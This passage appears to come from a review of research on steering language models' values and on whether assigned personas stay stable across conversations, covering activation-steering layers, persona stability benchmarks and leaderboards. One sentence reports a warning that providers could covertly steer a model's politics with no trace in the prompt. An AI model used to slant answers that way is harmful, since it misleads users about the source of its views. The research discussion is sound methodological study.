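The same direction can work, have little effect or backfire, depending on which layers a researcher adds it to. In one test by Yuemei Xu and colleagues, steering the layers they had selected raised Qwen3-8B's agreement by 1.62 points, while steering the same number of random layers raised it by 0.48. Steering every layer lowered agreement by 4.99 points and cut a measure of how varied the model's wording was from 0.90 to 0.50.

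A layer that predicts a model's perspective well can be a poor place to change it. In Llama-2, an attention head in layer 26 predicted politicians' positions with a correlation of 0.84, close to the best head's 0.85. Yet when Kim, Evans and Schein intervened only from layer 22 onwards, steering strength had almost no correlation with the essays' slant (−0.02). Intervening only in the earlier layers gave a correlation of 0.54. The later layers may contain a record of a perspective that has already shaped the answer, but they probably also contained fewer of the heads selected for steering, which could help explain the difference.

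The steering strength required also varies between models. Dang and Masud (2026), in *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, steered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on dilemmas such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. A strength of 0.2 was enough for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but Llama 3.2 needed 0.4, which made its output somewhat less fluent. Dang and Masud attribute this difference to a more rigid structure in Llama. It may instead be that 0.2 was a smaller push in Llama, because they didn't adjust the directions to a common length. For the same reason, their strength of 0.2 isn't comparable to the 20 used in the political study.

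Their steering also had side effects. They used one direction for traditional versus secular values and another for survival versus self-expression, meaning a priority on security versus a priority on personal freedom and quality of life. Steering the models along one direction also moved them 70% to 90% as far along the other. Dang and Masud point out that the two are also linked in human survey data, with a correlation of 0.474. If the scales are comparable, that correlation would predict a side effect about half the size of the intended shift, so the models linked the two more strongly than people do. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) found that the link persists when models are steered with prompts, so the added direction isn't its only cause.

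Averages can also hide failures. Steering Qwen3 with the self-expression direction moved it towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas (+0.15) but away from it in legal ones (−0.22). The net shift over all the dilemmas was almost exactly zero.

Results also vary with the texts used to find the direction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and changed only the texts and the positions in them from which the activations came, which substantially changed how often steering succeeded. The best positions were where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour, rather than where the behaviour had merely appeared in the text. On a test of cultural knowledge, *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) found that the best layer varied with the language, the type of question and the wording of the prompt.

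A weak result such as VALUEFLOW's may therefore come from one poor combination of texts, layer and strength. Prompts also vary in effectiveness, but trying another wording takes much less work than searching through layers.

### Why outsiders can't test closed models

To steer a model this way, a researcher has to read its activations and change them while it runs. Companies that sell access to closed models normally let customers send and receive text, and sometimes see the probabilities of a few words, but don't let them alter the model's computation. Four of the ten models in VALUEFLOW were closed (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so outsiders could test them only with prompts. Testing a direction found in an open model can't show how a closed one would respond, because each model has its own layers and arrangement of activations.

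The published comparisons therefore cover mostly small open models, the largest here having 32 billion parameters. They can't show whether Claude's resistance to rejecting benevolence would hold if its activations were steered, or whether larger models are generally harder to steer this way. The companies themselves could run these tests. They could also steer a model's politics without leaving any trace in the prompt, and Kim, Evans and Schein warn that providers might use the method to give deliberately biased answers.

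## Whether an assigned profile lasts

Activation steering can influence a model for as long as the model runs, but a prompt usually appears only once, at the start of a conversation, and later text can weaken its effect. Someone who tells a model to answer as a devout traditionalist wants it to adopt those values immediately and keep them when the conversation turns to chess or grammar. Control therefore requires producing the requested changes without causing others.

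Kovač and colleagues measured the unwanted changes in 2023, in the same paper as their comparison of sixteen models. They gave the PVQ and the VSM to the March version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, without assigning a perspective. They varied only the material around the questions, which had no obvious connection with values:

- the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article on one of six kinds of music, such as jazz or heavy metal
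- a short conversation in which GPT-4 played a user who wanted a game of chess, a history answer, a poem, a grammar check or a joke
- the format of the question, which could be a chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX

Kovač and colleagues tested each value with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the contexts' average scores with the spread of scores within each context. That spread came from 50 orderings of the answers. Because running many tests makes false positives more likely, they divided the usual 0.05 significance threshold by the number of values, giving 0.005 for the PVQ and 0.0083 for the VSM. The conversation topic and the format significantly shifted every value on both questionnaires. The music paragraphs significantly shifted every PVQ value except power, and every VSM value except power distance and masculinity.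 They call this the unexpected perspective shift effect.

A statistically significant shift can still be small. The next table shows how strongly the model's scores for the ten PVQ values correlated between contexts.

| What changed | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Music paragraph | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Conversation topic | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Question format | 0.05 | 0.86 |

In the human studies that Kovač and colleagues cite, the same correlation was 0.75 for Swedish soldiers before and after six months in Afghanistan, and 0.59 for people followed from age 20 to 28. The music paragraphs therefore left the model's priorities mostly unchanged, but some format changes altered them drastically.

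The lowest correlation came from switching from chat to C++, which lowered the scores for benevolence and universalism and raised the score for power. Models usually rate benevolence and universalism high and power low, so the same pattern would appear if the model had partly stopped distinguishing between the test items. Some of the format effect may therefore come from the model failing to answer the test properly.

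The paper also reports that the switch to C++ moved the model's power score by 5.86 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.53 for any value in the human studies. This comparison is misleading because the human figure is the change divided by the differences between people, which are large, while the model's figure is the change divided by the differences between runs that vary only in the order of the answers.

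### Sixty characters and five conversations

Because these experiments assigned no perspective, they couldn't show whether an assigned one survives a change of subject. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your role!*, tested this on 21 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families. All are now obsolete, but later work builds on the procedure:

1. Tell the model to be one of 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's fiction, or one of 50 famous people, such as Marilyn Monroe or Joseph Stalin.
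2. Have a second copy of the model play a human user, whose first message sets one of five topics. For chess, the message is just the opening move, "1. e4".
3. Let the two copies exchange three more messages.
4. Ask a PVQ question as the user's next message and record the answer. Do this separately for all 40 questions, each time after the same conversation.
5. Repeat for every persona and topic, then run the whole process five times.

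For the fictional characters, this takes 60 × 5 × 40 × 5 = 60,000 answers per model.

The researchers borrowed two measures from psychology. Rank-order stability is how well the personas' ranking on a value stays the same when the context changes. If Frodo values tradition more than Pippin after a game of chess, he should still value it more after a joke. Within-persona stability, which psychologists call ipsative stability, is how well one persona's ranking of the ten values stays the same across contexts.

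Suppose three of Tolkien's hobbits get these invented scores, the first after chess and the second after a joke.

| Persona | Benevolence | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frodo | 5.5, then 4.8 | 4.0, then 3.2 | 2.0, then 1.8 |
| Sam | 5.0, then 5.2 | 3.5, then 3.9 | 2.5, then 1.6 |
| Pippin | 4.5, then 5.0 | 3.0, then 3.6 | 1.5, then 2.2 |

On benevolence, the order changes from Frodo, Sam, Pippin to Sam, Pippin, Frodo. Frodo drops two places and the others rise one each. For n personas whose ranks change by d places, the rank correlation is

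1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1) / (3 × 8) = −0.5

A result of 1 would mean the hobbits stayed in the same order, and −1 would mean the order reversed. Tradition also gives −0.5 and power gives −1, so rank-order stability averages −0.67. Within-persona stability is 1, because each hobbit puts benevolence first, tradition second and power third both times. The model's answers still fit a sensible hobbit profile, but the differences between individual hobbits did not last.

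Kovač and colleagues average these correlations over every pair of topics. If a topic raises everyone's benevolence by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so rank-order stability can be high despite a shift that the 2023 test would detect.

### What the 2024 study found

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had the highest rank-order stability, at 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B scored 0.24 and 0.46. On the fictional characters, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.28 and the two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.20 and 0.15. The Llama 2 and Phi families generally scored lower.

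These correlations are low. If each score combines a part that belongs to the persona and a part that varies independently between conversations, the correlation is roughly the persona's share of the total variation. At 0.43, more than half the differences between characters would come from the conversation or from chance.

People's rank-order stability was 0.57 between ages 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Kovač and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the models, because the people had years to change and the models only a brief chat. But some of the models' instability may come from the study's obscure characters, such as Lungorthin and Thuringwethil. A model with little information about them could rank them almost at random in any conversation. Qwen-72B's much better result with famous people fits this explanation, though the researchers didn't test it.

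Models kept their own priorities much better without a persona. Within-persona stability was 0.84 for Mixtral, 0.73 for Qwen-72B and 0.62 for Zephyr. Every tuned model scored higher on this measure than its base version, but tuning affected rank-order stability less consistently. Kovač and colleagues suspect that training against unwanted behaviour makes villains harder to play, which would disturb an assigned profile but not the default one.

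Model size didn't explain the differences in stability. Stability rose with size in the Qwen family, but the larger Qwen models had also trained on more text. Llama 2 was unstable in most tests at every size, and three 7-billion-parameter Mistral models differed greatly from one another.

### Longer conversations

The main experiment used three generated messages. When the researchers extended the conversation to 43 messages with Mixtral-Instruct, the model's rank-order stability for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16. Almost all the decline came in the first 35 messages. They ran this test on one model, with one set of characters and one random seed, so the decline may follow a different pattern in other settings. In a separate test with 14 conversation topics, two models were also less stable when the opening message was longer.

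Within-persona stability stayed high throughout and rose after the longest conversations. As in the example of the hobbits, the model kept a consistent profile but lost the differences between characters. A further analysis confirmed that the characters drifted towards a similar, more neutral profile. The researchers blame instruction tuning, which mostly trains models to be assistants, though they didn't compare training methods on long conversations.

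A questionnaire may miss some of this drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed high-intensity personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. A model asked directly about its persona may draw on its instructions, so it can still describe the persona after it has begun to express it less strongly.

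### From values to actions

Kovač and colleagues also used three tasks to test whether the personas acted consistently. Tolkien's characters decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar, and whether to steal a lost bag, hand it to a bartender or return it to its owner. The famous people planned a schedule that could include religious practice. Rank-order stability, now calculated from actions instead of value scores, was 0.68 for religion, 0.31 for donations and 0.16 for the bag. Religion may have scored highest because the list includes two popes and the Dalai Lama, whose schedules are easy to distinguish from those of a singer like Elvis Presley.

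Model families that were more stable on the questionnaire were generally more stable on these tasks too. In the most stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more coins, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave fewer. The strongest of these correlations, between benevolence and giving in Mixtral, was below 0.3. The researchers see much room for improvement, but a faithful simulation might not produce much stronger correlations, since people's broad traits usually predict a specific behaviour only weakly.

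### The public leaderboard

Newer models have improved a great deal. The *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, run by the Flowers Team, the research group behind the 2024 study, covers 31 open-weight models. It includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and none from 2026. The site doesn't date its last update, but it lists Llama 4 Scout. A post by the programmer Willison (2025) shows people discussing the Llama 4 release on 8 April 2025, so the update came no earlier than that month.

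| Model | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 |
| Dummy baseline | −0.01 |

Mixtral, the most stable model in 2024, is now near the bottom. Its score of 0.28 isn't directly comparable with its earlier 0.43 and 0.50, because the Flowers Team changed the test. The new version adds 50 personas, some conversations include up to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from Reddit posts, and in some settings the simulated user is another persona. In most of the new conversations, each persona also gets its own topic, so a topic that raises benevolence now moves one persona past the others instead of raising them all. But the evaluation also includes the questionnaire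 without any conversation, which should be easier.

Small models still do badly, but beyond a certain size, larger models may not do better. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored lower than the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

The leaderboard also checks whether the simulated values are related to one another as Schwartz's theory predicts. The best model scored 0.845 on the comparative fit index, below the usual threshold of 0.90, and no model met the usual standard on the other two fit measures. The small sample of fifty personas may explain part of the shortfall. Still, a model can keep its personas in a steady order without giving them a human pattern of values.

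### PERSIST

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a broader test called PERSIST. The test covers 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters according to the abstract, but 29 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, according to the methods section. The researchers collected over two million answers to a Big Five questionnaire and to the Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They shuffled the questions 250 times, reworded them in 100 ways, and measured how much a model's answer to the same question varied on a five-point scale.

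Larger models varied less, but those with more than 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3, which Tosato and colleagues call substantial instability. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3, so a fairly steady model could also produce a figure like this. The larger models also gave more extreme answers, which the researchers note can reduce variation because answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

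A Buddhist monk persona made models' answers steadier, while one based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia made them more variable. Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency could be a sign of misalignment. One clinical profile is weak evidence for that, especially as a mental illness isn't a form of misalignment. The answers may also have varied because a list of symptoms doesn't specify unrelated traits.

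Most of the models tested varied their answers more when they reasoned first, although they were generally more confident in each answer. The researchers attribute the variation to the model writing a different justification each time and following it to a different conclusion. But they also had the models choose words with some randomness, which has many more chances to affect the answer when the reasoning is long. The extra variation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's portrayal of a character is less settled.

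When models could see their earlier questions and answers, variation fell in those above 50 billion parameters and rose, often greatly, in those below. Large models may use their earlier answers to stay consistent, while the longer text may confuse small ones. But the large group contained only four models. A test that counted each model once couldn't have produced the reported p-value of under 0.001, so the researchers presumably counted individual questions. The effect may be reliable in those four models but not hold for large models in general. The history also consisted entirely of questionnaire items, which help a model stay consistent more than a chat about chess would.

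Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the questions to suit a language model, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers varied about as much as they did with the original questions. Large models' answers varied more when questions were reworded than when they were reordered, which fits the sensitivity to wording that researchers found in political tests.

### How a controllable model can be unstable

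The 2023 controllability test gave the instruction immediately before each question, so it did not measure whether an assigned profile lasts through a conversation. Suppose a model told to value power scores 0.9 on power and averages 0.3 on everything else, for a C(P) of 0.6. If those scores became 0.6 and 0.5 after forty messages about chess, C(P) would fall to 0.1, but the test result would still be 0.6.

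The test is also coarser than rank-order stability. A model can get full marks for making Sauron, Saruman and the dragon Smaug all crave power, even if their ranking by desire for power changes with every topic. Although this hardly matters to a novelist who needs one villain, it matters to a researcher who wants to know which members of a simulated population would respond to an offer of promotion.

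A model that changes readily with an instruction may also change readily with irrelevant text. Kovač and colleagues compared six models across question formats in 2023. The March version of GPT-3.5, one of the two most controllable, shifted most on average, and OpenAssistant, the least controllable, shifted least. Zephyr was more controllable than GPT-4 on the PVQ, yet had the lowest rank-order stability (0.11) and the lowest stability in its ordering of values (0.13). No model had a persona in this comparison, so rank-order stability was calculated by treating different answer orderings as different people.

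Four models appear both on the leaderboard and in VALUEFLOW, which measured how far prompts moved the values in written answers.

| Model | Movement in VALUEFLOW | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | Most | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | Moderate | 0.74 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Moderate | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Least | 0.10 |

GLM-4 moved further than Qwen3 but kept its personas in order less reliably, so the better choice depends on which property matters more to the researcher. Phi-4 moved little and also kept its personas in order poorly. The small movement could cause the poor ordering, because if a model barely responds to personas, they all get similar scores and their order is mostly random. The same model could still have excellent within-persona stability, because it would give its default profile every time.

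A persona shouldn't be immovable either, since real people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) presents a different benchmark, also named PERSIST, that allows for this. It establishes a persona, then adds ambiguous or passing cues, and then applies pressure such as urgency or appeals to authority. A model does well if it keeps commitments firmly established in the conversation, asks for clarification when the evidence is unclear, and doesn't permanently change the persona without good evidence.
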